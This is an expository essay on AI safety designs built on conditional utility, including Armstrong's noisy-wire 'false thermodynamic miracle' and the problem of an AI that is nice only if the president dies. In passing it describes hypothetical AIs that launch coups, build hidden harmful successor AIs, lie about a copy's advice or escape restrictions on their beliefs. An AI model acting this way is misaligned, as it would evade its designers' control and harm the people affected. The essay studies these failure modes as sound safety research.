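The agent's earlier self does not object to its later choices, though they can seem odd, because the order in which the agent takes account of X and of the evidence makes no difference. For example, removing the worlds with a fire from the list of all possible worlds, and then those in which the alarm stays silent, leaves the same list as removing the silent worlds first. Rescaling the remaining probabilities also gives the same result in either order.

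Suppose that, before observing anything, the agent makes a plan with an instruction for each possible observation e. The expected utility of the plan is

P(not X) × c + Σ P(X and e) × E[u | X, e, plan]

The sum has one term for each possible observation. The action the plan prescribes after an observation affects only that observation's term, so the best plan maximises each term that has a positive probability. When the agent later observes e, it maximises the same quantity, so it carries out the plan and has no reason to bind its later self or change its own utility function. The best plan can prescribe any action only after an observation that is impossible in the counted worlds, since the term for that observation is zero.

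The warehouse agent can thus decide at nightfall to send a guard if the alarm sounds and the camera shows flames. It already knows that there will be a fire on nearly every night when this happens. Nights with a fire add the same amount to the expected utility of every plan, so this knowledge gives it no reason to plan differently. An agent can even plan to reverse its behaviour when an expected signal arrives, as the noisy wire case will show.

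This consistency depends on using one utility function throughout. Suppose the designer instead left the agent an ordinary money-maximiser and made its utility constant in the fire worlds only once the alarm had sounded. Before the alarm, the agent would foresee that its later self would fail to call the brigade. It would pay up to about £37 for a device that called automatically whenever the alarm sounded, because the device would save that much on average after the cost of false alarms. An agent with the conditional utility from the start would not pay for the device. Skyrms mentions a decision maker who learns correctly from an experiment but then always picks the worst option, and who might therefore do better not to learn. The money-maximiser would see its altered successor as much like that decision maker.

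### A test for the designer

Since the agent acts on the counted worlds that still fit the evidence, a designer needs to know whether what works there also works in the world the agent is actually in. Let u be the original utility function, before the designer replaced part of it with a constant, and suppose that u describes what the designer wants in the ignored worlds too. For each action a, define

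d(a) = E[u | not X, e, a] − E[u | X, e, a]

For each action a, d(a) is how much better or worse the action does, on average, in the ignored worlds than in the counted worlds, given the same evidence. If d(a) is the same for every action, the actions rank in the same order in both sets of worlds, so the agent's choice is also the best on average in the ignored worlds. If d(a) varies, the agent's choice may do worse in the ignored worlds than the best action there, but on average by no more than the difference between the largest and smallest values of d(a).

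After the camera shows flames, calling the fire brigade loses £1,000 in the counted worlds and gains £49,000 in the ignored ones, compared with doing nothing, so its d(a) is £50,000. Sending the guard gains £1,900 in the counted worlds and loses £100 in the ignored ones, not counting the danger to the guard, so its d(a) is −£2,000. The bound on the loss is £52,000. If there is a fire, the actual loss is £49,100, the difference between gaining £49,000 and losing £100.

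The same device would be harmless in an agent whose only job was to check last month's invoices. The right total for an invoice doesn't depend on whether the warehouse is on fire or somebody has faked the footage. d(a) is therefore the same for every action open to this agent, so it does its job properly however strong the evidence of a fire becomes.

After contrary evidence, the designer can rely on the scheme only if the counted worlds still consistent with that evidence resemble the real one in everything relevant to the agent's actions. Strictly, it is enough for the same action to be best in those worlds and the real one, which could happen by luck. But if the agent is cleverer than its designer, the designer cannot list all its possible actions and compare them one by one, so resemblance is the only general reason to expect the best action to be the same.

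The designer has to apply the test both to the agent's starting situation and to the evidence it will meet later. On a quiet night, the counted worlds look just like the real one, and the warehouse agent passes. It fails later, when the only counted worlds left are ones with broken alarms and intruders. If X is rare, the difficulty arises at once, because the agent's observations almost certainly come from a world it ignores. The counted worlds that remain are those where a rare accident happens to produce the same observations. *The president didn't die* describes a proposal by Daniel Dewey that can fail badly in this respect. The AI updates its models normally but replaces "not X" with X before making each prediction, so it might act in a peaceful city as if a nuclear war had destroyed it. To pass the test with a rare X, a designer has to find an accident that can leave the world looking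 and working just as it would have without the accident.

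## A worked case: the signal in the noisy wire

One accident of this kind is a burst of noise that happens to replace a signal with an identical one. Armstrong built his March 2015 thought experiment around it to answer a puzzle he had set himself. A designer must make an AI act as if some event were almost certain, while knowing that the event is almost impossible. The AI is much cleverer than the designer, knows everything the designer knows, and has to react sensibly when the event doesn't happen.

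The example has two AIs. A wire runs through a noisy gas to the second AI, which is off. If a particular 100-bit code, "ON", comes out of the wire, the second AI starts. If anything else comes out, it erases itself. The designer sends "ON", which will almost certainly get through unchanged, but there is a tiny probability, ε, that the gas molecules happen to move in a way that replaces the signal with 100 random bits. This event, the thermodynamic miracle, is condition X for the first AI, whose utility is constant in every world without it. Armstrong assumes that the first AI cannot cause a miracle or make one more likely.

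### Before and after the signal arrives

Let ε be one in a billion, which is far too high for a real gas but easy to work with. Before the signal arrives, the first AI believes that "ON" will come out with probability 1 − ε(1 − 2⁻¹⁰⁰), about a billionth short of certainty. In the counted worlds, however, all 2¹⁰⁰ possible sequences are equally likely, so the as-if weight on "ON" is 2⁻¹⁰⁰, or about 8 × 10⁻³¹. The first AI therefore acts as if the second AI will stay off.

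Then "ON" comes out, as the first AI expected. This rules out every world in which a miracle produced some other code. The only counted worlds left are those in which the random bits spelled "ON", which had a prior probability of only ε × 2⁻¹⁰⁰. The first AI now believes in a miracle even less than before. But its as-if weights compare counted worlds only with one another, and the second AI is on in all the counted worlds that remain, so the as-if weight on "the second AI is on" rises from 2⁻¹⁰⁰ to one.

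Armstrong calls this a false thermodynamic miracle. The first AI acts as if the molecules had replaced the signal with a perfect copy, while the designer knows that the original signal went through. Armstrong suggests that a designer could make the first AI act as if almost anything were true by connecting the wire to something other than the second AI.

Some readers of Armstrong's post had trouble with the second step. One assumed that after "ON" came through, the first AI would see no further benefit in acting and would stop or go into standby. This reader couldn't see why it would reverse its earlier behaviour, and suggested making its utility depend on whether it had returned to its initial configuration. Another commenter replied that the first AI sees "ON" whether the signal passed normally or a miracle reproduced it. Its actions make no difference to its utility in the first case,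 so it acts as if the second holds, and behaves like an ordinary AI that knows the second AI is on. The next day, the first reader explained that they had mistaken the device for an off switch. The first AI applies the same rule throughout, but the rule leads to different actions once "ON" has arrived, without any instruction in the utility function to halt or to "backtrack", Armstrong's word for the reversal.

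### Preparing for an outcome it expects to undo

The first AI acts on the assumption that the second AI will stay off, even though it knows it will almost certainly have to reverse what it does. According to Armstrong, it does so because in nearly all the worlds where it reverses course, its actions don't affect its utility. Among the worlds where its actions do affect its utility, those with a reversal have a total probability of ε × 2⁻¹⁰⁰, and those without one have a total probability of ε(1 − 2⁻¹⁰⁰), about 10³⁰ times as large.

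Suppose the second AI's job is to run a factory overnight, and the first AI can hire a crew of people to do the work instead. The crew costs £2,000 and produces goods worth £10,000 if the second AI stays off. If the second AI starts, the crew produces nothing and gets in its way, and the first AI must pay another £3,000 to send everyone home. The table gives the first AI's payoffs, where u is the money gained.

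| World | Probability | Second AI | Hire the crew | Hire nobody |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Miracle, some other code comes out | ε(1 − 2⁻¹⁰⁰) | Off | £8,000 | £0 |
| Miracle, "ON" comes out | ε × 2⁻¹⁰⁰ | On | −£5,000 | £0 |
| No miracle, "ON" comes out | 1 − ε | On | c | c |

The bottom row is the same for both choices, so only the top two matter. Hiring the crew is worth the cost if the gain in the first row times its probability exceeds the loss in the second row times its probability. Any gain above about 4 × 10⁻²⁷ pounds would be enough, and the gain here is £8,000. An ordinary money-maximiser would have −£5,000 and £0 in the bottom row, so with ε at one in a billion it would hire the crew only if the gain in the first row exceeded about £5 trillion.

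The first AI's best plan at the outset is therefore to hire the crew and send it home if "ON" comes out, and the AI has no reason to abandon this plan later.

The first AI will do very little to make the reversal cheap, though. Suppose the crew would accept a contract with free cancellation for an extra penny. The designer would want the first AI to pay, since the clause will almost certainly save £3,000. The first AI multiplies the £3,000 by 2⁻¹⁰⁰ and declines. The same reasoning applies to irreversible preparations, and it leads to the more general objection that such an agent will sacrifice anything in the worlds it ignores. A designer who relies on backtracking has to make sure the first AI can't do anything beforehand that would be expensive to undo.

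### Why the identical signal passes the design test

Once "ON" has arrived, the counted and ignored worlds differ only in how some gas molecules moved a moment earlier, which has no bearing on the first AI's choices. In both, the same bits have reached the same receiver and the second AI has started at the same moment. Whatever works best in the counted worlds therefore also works best in the real one.

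The different positions of the molecules will eventually have some effect. In *Low Impact Artificial Intelligences*, Armstrong and Levinstein (2017) send a signal through an unstable gas to decide whether an AI gets switched on. They note that chaotic processes such as the weather will turn out differently depending on whether the signal passed. But if the AI can't predict the direction of these differences, they don't change the average result of any action, and the test concerns only averages.

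The warehouse agent failed the test because a fire leaves many traces. A false miracle leaves only the signal, unless the designer creates another trace by accident. If an instrument recorded the gas and the first AI read that the molecules had behaved normally, a miracle alone would no longer fit the evidence. The only counted worlds left would be those where a miracle had happened and the instrument had failed to record it. If the instrument were infallible, no counted worlds would be left, and the first AI would be indifferent between all its options.

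The first AI doesn't pass the test before the signal arrives, and the designer doesn't want it to. At that stage the designer wants it to make plans that don't use the second AI, even though the second AI will almost certainly be available. The test matters after the signal, when the first AI has to keep working in a world where the second AI is running.

Armstrong and O'Rourke rely on a similar resemblance in their causal counterfactual. The agent can't tell the auxiliary events apart from the ordinary event that people use to steer it. At the bar, for example, the concert robot can't distinguish a guest whose wristband staff checked and left in place from a guest nobody checked. That check corresponds to the miracle that leaves the code in place.

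### When coincidence is not the best explanation

The argument so far assumes that, in the counted worlds, "ON" can come out only by coincidence. A real agent would consider other explanations, and almost any of them would be more likely than a coincidence with probability 2⁻¹⁰⁰. The AI safety researcher Paul Christiano had raised a related difficulty a few weeks earlier, about a general method proposed by Armstrong (2015). *Un-manipulable counterfactuals* suggests finding a random event that the AI can't manipulate, such as a chaotic process or a recorded result that nobody has yet revealed, and making whatever the designer cares about depend on it. Christiano commented that conditioning on extremely unlikely events can lead to strange beliefs, including sceptical hypotheses about the world, and that this limits how improbable the event can safely be.

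Suppose that the first AI learns what came out of the wire only from a status light, and that the light wrongly shows "ON" once in a trillion times. In the counted worlds, a false "ON" is then about 10¹⁸ times as likely as a run of random bits that spells "ON". When the light comes on, the first AI acts as if the light is faulty and the second AI is still off, so the first AI keeps the factory crew and the backtracking never happens. More evidence would help only if it brought the probability of every such error well below 2⁻¹⁰⁰, which no physical instrument could plausibly do.

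A shorter code would reduce the problem. With 20 bits, the random output spells "ON" about one time in a million, so coincidence is about a million times as likely as a false report from the status light. The first AI would then backtrack as intended. Before the signal arrived, its as-if weight on "ON" would be about one in a million, which is still low enough for most preparations to seem worthwhile. The code has to be long enough that the first AI disregards the second AI beforehand, but short enough that coincidence remains the most likely explanation afterwards. Armstrong's 100 bits are short enough only if the agent is practically certain of what it observes.

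### What counts as a miracle

The utility function also has to specify which worlds contain a miracle, and Armstrong says that the miracle must happen "at the point of interest". A reader asked what would follow if one happened elsewhere. For example, a miracle might replace the zeros just after the last bit of the code with more zeros. "ON" would get through unchanged, but a loose definition would still count this world. The first AI would then count worlds in which sending the signal worked.

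The effect could be large. If 1% of the probability of the counted worlds came from miracles that missed the signal, the as-if weight on "ON" would be about 1% instead of 2⁻¹⁰⁰. The first AI would still favour hiring the crew, but it would now pay for the cancellation clause, which would be worth £30 to it.

Partial miracles would be a bigger problem. A disturbance that replaces one of the hundred bits with a random bit leaves the code unchanged half the time, and molecules are much more likely to scramble one bit than a hundred. If the definition counted any disturbance, single-bit disturbances would probably make up most of the counted worlds, and the as-if weight on "ON" would be near one half. The definition therefore has to require that the gas replaces the whole code. It must also exclude human tampering with the wire, which is far more likely than a thermodynamic miracle and which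 the first AI might be able to arrange.

Armstrong treated the definition as a practical difficulty and asked his readers to look for theoretical flaws first. Part of the difficulty disappears in the formalism he later developed with O'Rourke, where nobody has to inspect the gas because the indicator of X is a number attached to each complete record of the agent's observations and actions. If the record contains some other code from the wire, a miracle must have happened, and the indicator is 1. If it contains "ON", the indicator is the probability of a miracle given "ON", which is very nearly ε × 2⁻¹⁰⁰. Armstrong and O'Rourke add that two events have the same indicator if they are indistinguishable under the world model, and that if no natural event fits a given indicator, the designer can always use the toss of a suitably weighted coin as X.

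The designer still has to get the number right. If the designer forgot the factor of 2⁻¹⁰⁰ and gave every "ON" record an indicator of ε, those records would have about the same total weight as the records with other codes, and the as-if weight on "ON" would again be about one half.

### How people would react to a real miracle

Before the signal arrives, the first AI plans for a world in which the designer has sent "ON" and something else has come out. The people in that world have just seen a failure they thought practically impossible. The first AI's plans depend on what they do next, so it has to predict their actions.

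A post from the same series, *humans get different counterfactuals*, describes two ways this could spoil the scheme. People might conclude that all their models of the world are wrong, and behave erratically. Or they might ignore the failure and switch the second AI on anyway. In the second case, the first AI would act as if the second AI were going to start after a short delay, and would have little reason to hire a crew for the night. Armstrong and Levinstein mention the same two reactions when discussing their own wire.

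Christiano made a similar point about Armstrong's older example of the explosives. Suppose the button that detonates them works 99.9999% of the time, and the AI acts as if they will never go off. If someone pressed the button and nothing happened, the people in charge would probably panic and turn the AI off some other way. An AI that expected this would still have a reason to avoid a button press.

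*Humans get different counterfactuals* proposes giving people a more ordinary explanation. The signal first passes through a gate that blocks it one time in a hundred, and then through the gas. The designer ensures that people can't distinguish a failure at the gate from a failure in the gas, although the AI may be able to. If the second AI doesn't start, people will blame the gate. They will be right with probability of about 1 − 100ε, so if ε is one in a billion, the chance that the gas was responsible is only about one in ten million. A failure that happens once in a hundred times won't make anyone doubt their whole picture of reality. It is also common enough for people to plan for it, for example by committing not to try again at once or by taking out insurance.

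The first AI still counts only the worlds with a miracle in the gas, but the people in those worlds now behave as if the gate had failed. The drawback is that the gate will actually block the signal one time in a hundred. The post therefore rules out the method where a failure would be catastrophic, for example by releasing a dangerous AI.

A designer who can accept a real failure rate of 1% may not need the gas. The probability of X doesn't affect the first AI's choices, so X could be a random scrambling of the code at the gate, as long as the first AI can't influence it. People would then have the right explanation for the failure, and nobody would need to disguise one failure as another. This agrees with Christiano's general advice to condition on reasonably likely events rather than extremely unlikely ones.

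### A predictor in place of the gas

Armstrong also describes a version that needs no gas and no constant utility. He adapted it from a puzzle in the forum post *Problematic Problems for TDT*. Under timeless decision theory (TDT), an agent chooses as though it were also deciding for any simulation of itself. In the puzzle, a reliable predictor called Omega shows such an agent ten boxes and lets it take one. Omega has already simulated the agent's choice and put $1 million in the box the agent was least likely to take, or in the lowest-numbered box if there was a tie. The agent can do no better than to pick each box with 10% probability. All the boxes are then tied, so the money is in box 1, and anyone who is not the simulated agent can work this out and take the money.

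In Armstrong's version, the agent assigns probabilities to sequences of bits. Omega runs the agent to find the probability it gives each of the 2¹⁰⁰ possible sequences, and sends the least likely one down the wire. If several are tied, it sends the first in alphabetical order, which begins with the sequence of all zeros. If the agent gives one sequence a higher probability, Omega sends a different one. The smallest of 2¹⁰⁰ probabilities that add up to one can't be more than 2⁻¹⁰⁰, and it reaches that value only if all of them are equal, so the agent does best by treating every sequence as equally likely. Omega then sends a hundred zeros, as the designer knew it would. If the designer has made a hundred zeros the "ON" code, the second AI starts, although the agent gave this a probability of only 2⁻¹⁰⁰.

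Unlike the AI with the gas, this one has an inaccurate belief, because it assigns a tiny probability to something that is bound to happen. It would gain by finding a way round the restriction, and a capable AI might find one. Armstrong noticed this problem when he first considered the trick in February 2015. He saw that an AI that upgraded its method of estimating probabilities might be able to calculate what the old method would have produced. The comments on *Problematic Problems for TDT* give a simple example, in which an agent that finds any difference between its source code and the simulated agent's, even in a programmer's comment, can conclude that Omega did not simulate it. It can then predict Omega's choice as easily as an outsider can.

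Armstrong trusted the physical version more because he thought it was easier to define a thermodynamic miracle at a given place and time than to be sure that an AI would never escape the computational restriction, or that the arrangement would stay stable and well defined. He also doubted that a real agent would assign exactly equal probability to all 2¹⁰⁰ sequences. If a small error made one sequence slightly less probable than all the others, Omega would send that sequence instead of the zeros, and the second AI would erase itself.

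## When the event is public: the case of the president's death

The noisy wire works because a false miracle leaves almost no trace, but everyone would hear about the event in Armstrong's next problem. In *Help needed: nice AIs and presidential deaths*, he supposes that the US president might die of natural causes next 1 April, and that programmers can build an AI that will be "nice" if the president dies that day. If the president lives, nobody knows what the AI will do, and it might be dangerous. Armstrong asks whether the programmers can extend its niceness to the world where the president survives, without first working out what niceness is.

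A reader asked why anyone who could program niceness for one situation couldn't program it for all of them. Armstrong replied that the puzzle came from his work on AIs designed to have little effect on the world. Some of those designs guaranteed a low impact only under a condition that would almost certainly not be met, and he wanted the guarantee to hold generally. "Nice" stands in for any such guarantee. He chose a president's death because it matters a great deal but, unlike an asteroid impact, doesn't overwhelm everything else.

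Here X is the president's death. The designer trusts the agent in the counted worlds, but the agent will probably have to work in an ignored one.

A reader suggested a thermodynamic miracle that turns the vice president into a copy of the president. X would hold because the president had died, but the country would still seem to have the same president. Armstrong replied that he had deliberately picked an event for which the necessary miracle was "extremely hard to define". A programmer can write down the hundred bits of the "ON" code, but nobody can write down the arrangement of molecules that makes up a particular person. Even if the copy were perfect, people would still have to explain the president's corpse and the vice president's disappearance. An accident at a single point in the wire can also replace the signal before anyone reads it, whereas news of a president's death reaches hospitals,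 newspapers, markets and foreign governments by many routes at once.

### Hoping that good behaviour carries over

Armstrong lists six solutions that fail. The simplest is to leave the AI alone and hope for the best. To show the danger, he supposes that the vice president is a warmonger who will start a nuclear war if made president but is otherwise harmless. An AI with the rule "if the vice president ever becomes president, launch a coup" is safe in both worlds, because it does nothing if the president lives. An AI with the rule "launch a coup on 2 April" behaves the same way if the president dies, but if the president lives, it overthrows a government that posed no danger. The designer could not tell which rule the AI follows by watching it in the counted worlds.

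One reader thought the problem could easily be fixed by having the code check whether the president is alive before it starts a coup. Armstrong agreed that this would deal with the coup, but the coup was only an example, and a designer can't write a check for a problem that nobody has foreseen. Another reader doubted that niceness in one world was worth much, since it might be a coincidence, like a coin landing on its edge, and a small change in conditions might end it.

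The second idea is to forbid the AI to base anything on X, the president's death, in the hope that it will then behave the same way in both worlds. But the AI can use something closely tied to X instead, such as newspaper reports of the death. It could cooperate with people if the papers carry an obituary and ignore them otherwise. If it were forbidden to use the papers too, the AI could still use the funeral, the swearing-in, or any combination of smaller events that would hardly ever occur together if the president were alive. To rule out every such substitute, the designer would have to stop the AI from using much of what it knows about the world.

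### Disbelief and model-editing

The third idea is to make the AI assume that the president died, whatever evidence it sees. It must then explain why the president keeps appearing in public, and the obvious explanation is a conspiracy to hide the death. Armstrong points out that each time the AI fails to find the conspirators, it concludes that they are more powerful than it had thought.

An example with invented numbers shows how quickly the AI can come to believe in a vast conspiracy. Suppose it initially thinks a small conspiracy is 99 times as likely as a vast one. A search would expose a small conspiracy nine times in ten, but a vast one only once in a hundred. After one fruitless search, the small conspiracy is only ten times as likely as the vast one. After two, the odds are about even, and after three, the AI gives the vast conspiracy a probability of about 91%. An ordinary agent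 would conclude from the same searches that there was no conspiracy. If people show the AI evidence that would be impossible to fake under the laws of physics, it decides that those laws are wrong. It may still be nice, but it will act as if conspiracies were invisible and the accepted laws of physics were false.

Conditional utility has the same problem. By Armstrong and O'Rourke's Theorem 13, an agent whose utility is constant if the president lives behaves like the disbelieving AI, provided it can't affect whether the president dies. On 2 April it watches the president give a speech and correctly concludes that the president is alive, but it still looks for conspirators, much as the warehouse agent sent a guard after an intruder.

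The similarity extends to what the two agents say. If the conditional agent chooses its words for their effect on its utility, it will announce the president's death whenever the disbelieving AI would. It will also act as if physics were false, as long as it assigns some probability to physics being false.

The designer's guarantee is of little use by this point. A designer who checked that the AI would be nice if the president died was probably thinking of an ordinary death, after which a successor takes office.

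One reader of *Help needed* suggested keeping the false belief brief. If the AI had to hold it for only an hour to become nice, people could isolate the AI for that hour and then show it the truth. But the reader also noted that if the niceness depended on the belief, it would vanish once somebody convinced the AI that the president was alive.

Daniel Dewey's model-editing proposal, the fourth on Armstrong's list, avoids the conspiracies. The AI learns that the president is alive, but before each prediction it changes "the president lived" to "the president died" in all its models of the world. This small change to the stored data can completely change the world they describe.

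To show what goes wrong, Armstrong supposes that the president's death makes nuclear war inevitable and that the war leaves Paris a crater. The model-editing AI walks through an intact Paris and acts as if the city were in ruins. When it sees an army barracks, it digs to find out whether any of the building is left. At a flower show, it hears that roses grow badly in southern Quebec. It concludes that a post-war protectorate there must be exaggerating its harvests, and writes to warn a nonexistent American emperor.

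| Agent | Belief about the president | How it treats intact Paris |
|---|---|---|
| Disbelieving AI | Dead | Someone has hidden the crater, perhaps with fake buildings |
| Conditional-utility agent | Alive | As the disbelieving AI does, though it knows better |
| Model-editing AI | Alive, until the edit | A record of what stood there before the bombs fell |

The conditional agent weights worlds by P(w | X, e), so every world that guides its choices has to fit its evidence e. The model-editing AI starts from P(w | e), changes X and works out the consequences again, so the worlds that guide its choices don't have to fit what it sees. It uses real evidence well, but for the benefit of a different world. The conditional agent at least takes account of the walls it sees. If war were merely likely after the president's death, the conditional agent would probably act as if the war had never started,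 or had spared Paris, since either would explain what it sees more simply than fake buildings would.

Another reader suggested asking the AI what a copy of itself would advise if it lived in the world where the president had died. But the designer knows only that the copy wants to be nice in its own world. The copy may not know what would be nice in this world, and the real AI might lie about what the copy would advise.

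### Decisions and values that depend only on consequences

The last two failures involve a Bayes net, a diagram whose nodes represent facts and whose arrows run from facts to others that depend on them. The president's death would be one node, with arrows leading towards "warmongering president" and "nuclear war". The AI is nice if the president dies. If its choices depend only on the downstream nodes, and never directly on the death, it might seem that the AI must also be nice if the president survives.

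Armstrong's fifth attempt applies this restriction to decisions. It fails because almost anything can be a decision, including building a second AI that finds out whether the president died, behaves well if so and does something terrible if not. The first AI would still be following the restriction, since it could decide to build the second AI without checking on the president itself.

The sixth attempt applies the restriction to values. The AI must score worlds by the downstream nodes alone, so building the second AI has no value to it unless the results score well. This would work if all the nodes were like "nuclear war", but a node can also be defined as "nuclear war if the president died, and peace if the president lived". An AI that wants this node to be false tries to prevent war if the president died and peace if the president lived. Its values still depend on the president's death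 through the node's definition, even though they don't mention it directly.

### Natural categories

The sixth failure involves the same difficulty as Nelson Goodman's puzzle about induction. Goodman, a philosopher, invented the colour words "grue" and "bleen" to show that past observations support strange predictions as well as sensible ones. In *Green emeralds, grue diamonds*, Armstrong adapts them to his problem. An object is grue if it is green when X holds and blue when X fails, and bleen if it is blue when X holds and green when X fails. We can't dismiss these words just because their definitions mention X, since someone who grew up with them could define green as "grue when X holds and bleen when it fails" and make the same complaint about our words.

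Armstrong argues that whether a category is natural depends on the universe and on the evidence people expect to find there. On Earth, we can learn an object's colour in a lit basement without knowing the time, and learn the time from a clock without knowing anything about the object. We hardly ever learn that something is "currently grue" without learning its colour and the time separately. He imagines a planet where green suns always shine while a blue sun rises and sets. Diamonds there look green or blue depending on whether the blue sun is up, so the inhabitants find "grue" a useful word and can test for it by hardness. One commenter thought the agent mattered more than its surroundings, because an agent with an internal lamp that kept changing colour would find grue simpler than green.

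*Grue, bleen and natural categories* turns this into a formula. Let Z be a variable that is either true or false, and e the evidence. Z is a natural category, relative to X, if this ratio is the same whatever evidence arrives:

[P(X and Z | e) × P(not X and not Z | e)] / [P(X and not Z | e) × P(not X and Z | e)]

The ratio measures how strongly X and Z are correlated. It must stay the same as the agent learns more, but X and Z don't have to be independent.

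Suppose that a nuclear war has a 50% chance of breaking out if the president dies and a 1% chance otherwise. The ratio is 99 when Z is "nuclear war". The other candidate for Z is "nuclear war XOR X", which is true if there is a war and the president doesn't die, or if the president dies and there is no war. With these numbers, its ratio is also 99.

Now a seismograph gives a reading that is ten times as likely in a nuclear war as in peacetime, whether or not the president is alive. The odds of war rise tenfold in both cases, so the ratio for "nuclear war" stays at 99, but the ratio for "nuclear war XOR X" falls to 0.99. The reading makes the XOR variable less likely to be true if the president died and more likely if the president lived, so nobody can tell whether it is evidence for or against that variable without knowing about X. Of the two variables, only "nuclear war" therefore qualifies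 as a natural category.

Armstrong notes that real evidence could always include a sentence that mixes colour and time as "grue" does, and that the ratio would change for a reader who believed it even slightly. He therefore requires that the logarithm of the ratio vary little across the expected evidence. A designer could still hide a bad variable inside a good one by defining a variable that nearly always means "nuclear war" but rarely means "nuclear war XOR X". To exclude this, he requires that no closely related variable be more natural, but says he isn't certain that his definition captures the idea.

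### Limiting how far X may shift a variable

Natural categories would be enough if the AI were nice under every possible combination of circumstances. But a real designer could check only the likely combinations, so the AI might misbehave in a combination that almost never occurs if the president dies but is common if the president lives.

Armstrong's remedy is to limit how much X affects the variables in the AI's values. For every combination of values these variables can take, the probability if X holds divided by the probability if X fails must lie between 1/100 and 100. So if the AI misbehaves in one case in a million when the president dies, it can misbehave in at most one in ten thousand when the president lives. He also forbids combining a variable that X hardly affects with one that it strongly affects, because the combination could hide the larger shift.

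The limit excludes newspaper reports of the death, which are nearly certain in one world and very rare in the other, so it deals with the loophole in the second attempt, at least for values. If the chance of war is 50% after a death and 1% otherwise, the variable "nuclear war" passes, because the death makes war 50 times as likely. But the variable fails in Armstrong's original story, where the warmonger is certain to start a war. Peace then has zero probability if the president dies and a high probability if the president lives, so the ratio is zero and the AI can't use the variable that matters most. In a sense this is the right result, because if the designer has checked the AI's good behaviour only in wartime, it may not behave well in peacetime.

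A reader asked about a variable that records whether the AI has built another AI with a particular program. The program might start a nuclear war only if X holds, but its text would be the same either way. Armstrong replied that a later war would be evidence that the program existed only if X held, so the variable wasn't natural. The reader pointed out that the same argument would rule out variables describing the AI's useful work. Armstrong agreed and proposed using final outcomes instead, such as whether an asteroid hits the Earth. The discussion also covered the size of the limit, since making nuclear war a hundred times as likely is not safe. One suggestion was to lower the limit to two, with an exception for the outcome the AI is supposed to change.

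Armstrong wrote that he was not yet sure the idea was sound. If the rule against combined variables fails, the AI has no incentive either to do harm or to stay nice in the world where the president lives. *Green emeralds, grue diamonds* adds that a powerful AI could change which categories are natural. It could make bleen easier to observe than blue by hiding objects in boxes, smashing clocks and installing "bleen detectors" everywhere.

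### Whether the problem has an answer

One commenter on *Help needed* called the problem "ill-posed" because extending the AI's niceness means modifying the AI, and Armstrong hadn't said which modifications would count as an extension. Armstrong replied that he was trying to find this out, and that the challenge was to do it without defining niceness. The commenter answered that someone might well extend niceness without a definition, but would have no way to know they had succeeded.

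The objection is right that a solution needs some standard of success. Natural categories supply one that doesn't mention niceness. The AI should value the same variables in both worlds, and those variables should keep their meaning when X changes. An engineer could in principle check this. But meeting the standard can't establish that the result is what people meant by "nice", because people sometimes want behaviour to depend on X. A nice AI might send condolences if the president died, but it shouldn't send them to the family of a living president. A reader of Armstrong's later work gave a similar example of a factory robot that sorts two kinds of object but should leave alone the specimens in a display case for visitors. A rule that treated like objects alike would have the robot sort those too.

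Armstrong told another commenter he thought the problem could be solved with a good definition of "concept". He later pursued this idea as concept extrapolation. *Concept Extrapolation* (Franklin, Gorman and colleagues, 2023) defines this as taking a concept, feature or goal from a narrow training context and extending it safely to a more general one. Conditional utility gives the agent no goal in the ignored worlds, whereas concept extrapolation is an attempt to work out what its goal there should be.

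The later work also replaced the imaginary coup with experiments. In a similar failure, which machine learning researchers call goal misgeneralisation, a system learns a goal that fits its training but is wrong in use. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) points out that this can happen even if the designer specifies the goal perfectly. Its example is CoinRun, a simple video game that rewards an agent only for collecting a coin. If the coin is always at the right-hand end during training, the agent learns to go to the end of the level. Like the two coup rules, "get the coin" and "go right" lead to the same behaviour until the circumstances change.

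Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023) trained a *CoinRun* agent on 100,000 such levels, then tested it on 50,000 with the coin in random places. It reached the coin in 59.13% of them, hardly better than the 55.50% for a simple program that kept moving right. Their method, a proprietary algorithm called ACE, let an agent explore 50 of the new levels without rewards. It compared what it saw there with its training data and produced two candidate goals, which corresponded to the coin and the right-hand end. An agent that pursued the average of the two reached the coin in 65.42% of levels. When a person chose between the goals after seeing a typical picture of success for each, the figure rose to 71.70%.

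This partly answers the commenter who asked how anyone would recognise success. The person choosing between the pictures only had to recognise the goal, not define it. But the choice was between two goals in a small game, and someone comparing plans for governing a country might not see what was wrong with the bad one.

In AXRP's *Concept Extrapolation with Stuart Armstrong*, a 2022 podcast interview, host Daniel Filan raised the problem of grue again. Past evidence that someone wants a high bank balance also fits a goal that switches to wanting a low one once the Bitcoin blockchain reaches a certain length. An AI can't compromise between these two goals, because they are exact opposites after that point. Armstrong replied that an AI should ignore such reversals unless something in the person's behaviour hints at them, just as scientists ignore them when predicting the colour of emeralds.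 He said no theory shows that concept extrapolation must work or that it must fail, so researchers would have to find out largely by experiment.

The president's case would be hard to test in this way. ACE could explore the new levels before it had to act well in them, and a bad move there did no harm. But an AI that was trustworthy only if the president died would already be free to act in the world where the president survived while it gathered the evidence it needed to behave well there.

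## How ignored worlds regain influence when the scheme is imperfect

The AI in the president's case has no guidance in the world where it will probably have to work. A real agent might get some guidance there by accident if its utility varies slightly in worlds it is supposed to ignore, or if its code misclassifies some of those worlds as counted. Armstrong and O'Rourke's Theorem 13 applies only when utility is exactly constant in the ignored worlds. The calculations below extend its proof to imperfect cases, using invented numbers. Results without a named author are such extensions and do not come from the literature.

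### A utility that is not quite constant

Suppose that utility in the ignored worlds is c + d × v, where v is some other utility function and d is a small positive number, the residual slope. It might come from a forgotten reward for saving electricity, or from errors in a utility function that the agent learned from examples. If the agent cannot affect X, the difference in expected utility between actions a and b is

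P(X | e) × Δu + P(not X | e) × d × Δv

Here Δu is the advantage of a over b in the counted worlds, measured by u, and Δv is its advantage in the ignored worlds, measured by v. If the two have opposite signs, the ignored worlds decide the choice when

P(X | e) / P(not X | e) < d × |Δv| / |Δu|

When the stakes are about equal, this happens once the odds of X fall below d. In the table, d is one in a million. The odds of X start even, and each piece of evidence divides them by 1,000.

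| Pieces of evidence against X | Odds of X | Influence of ignored worlds, relative to counted worlds |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 to 1 | One millionth |
| 1 | 1 to 1,000 | One thousandth |
| 2 | 1 to 1,000,000 | Equal |
| 3 | 1 to 1,000,000,000 | 1,000 times as great |

A designer who tested the agent with no evidence or one piece of evidence would probably see no sign of v, even though v would determine nearly everything the agent did after two more pieces.

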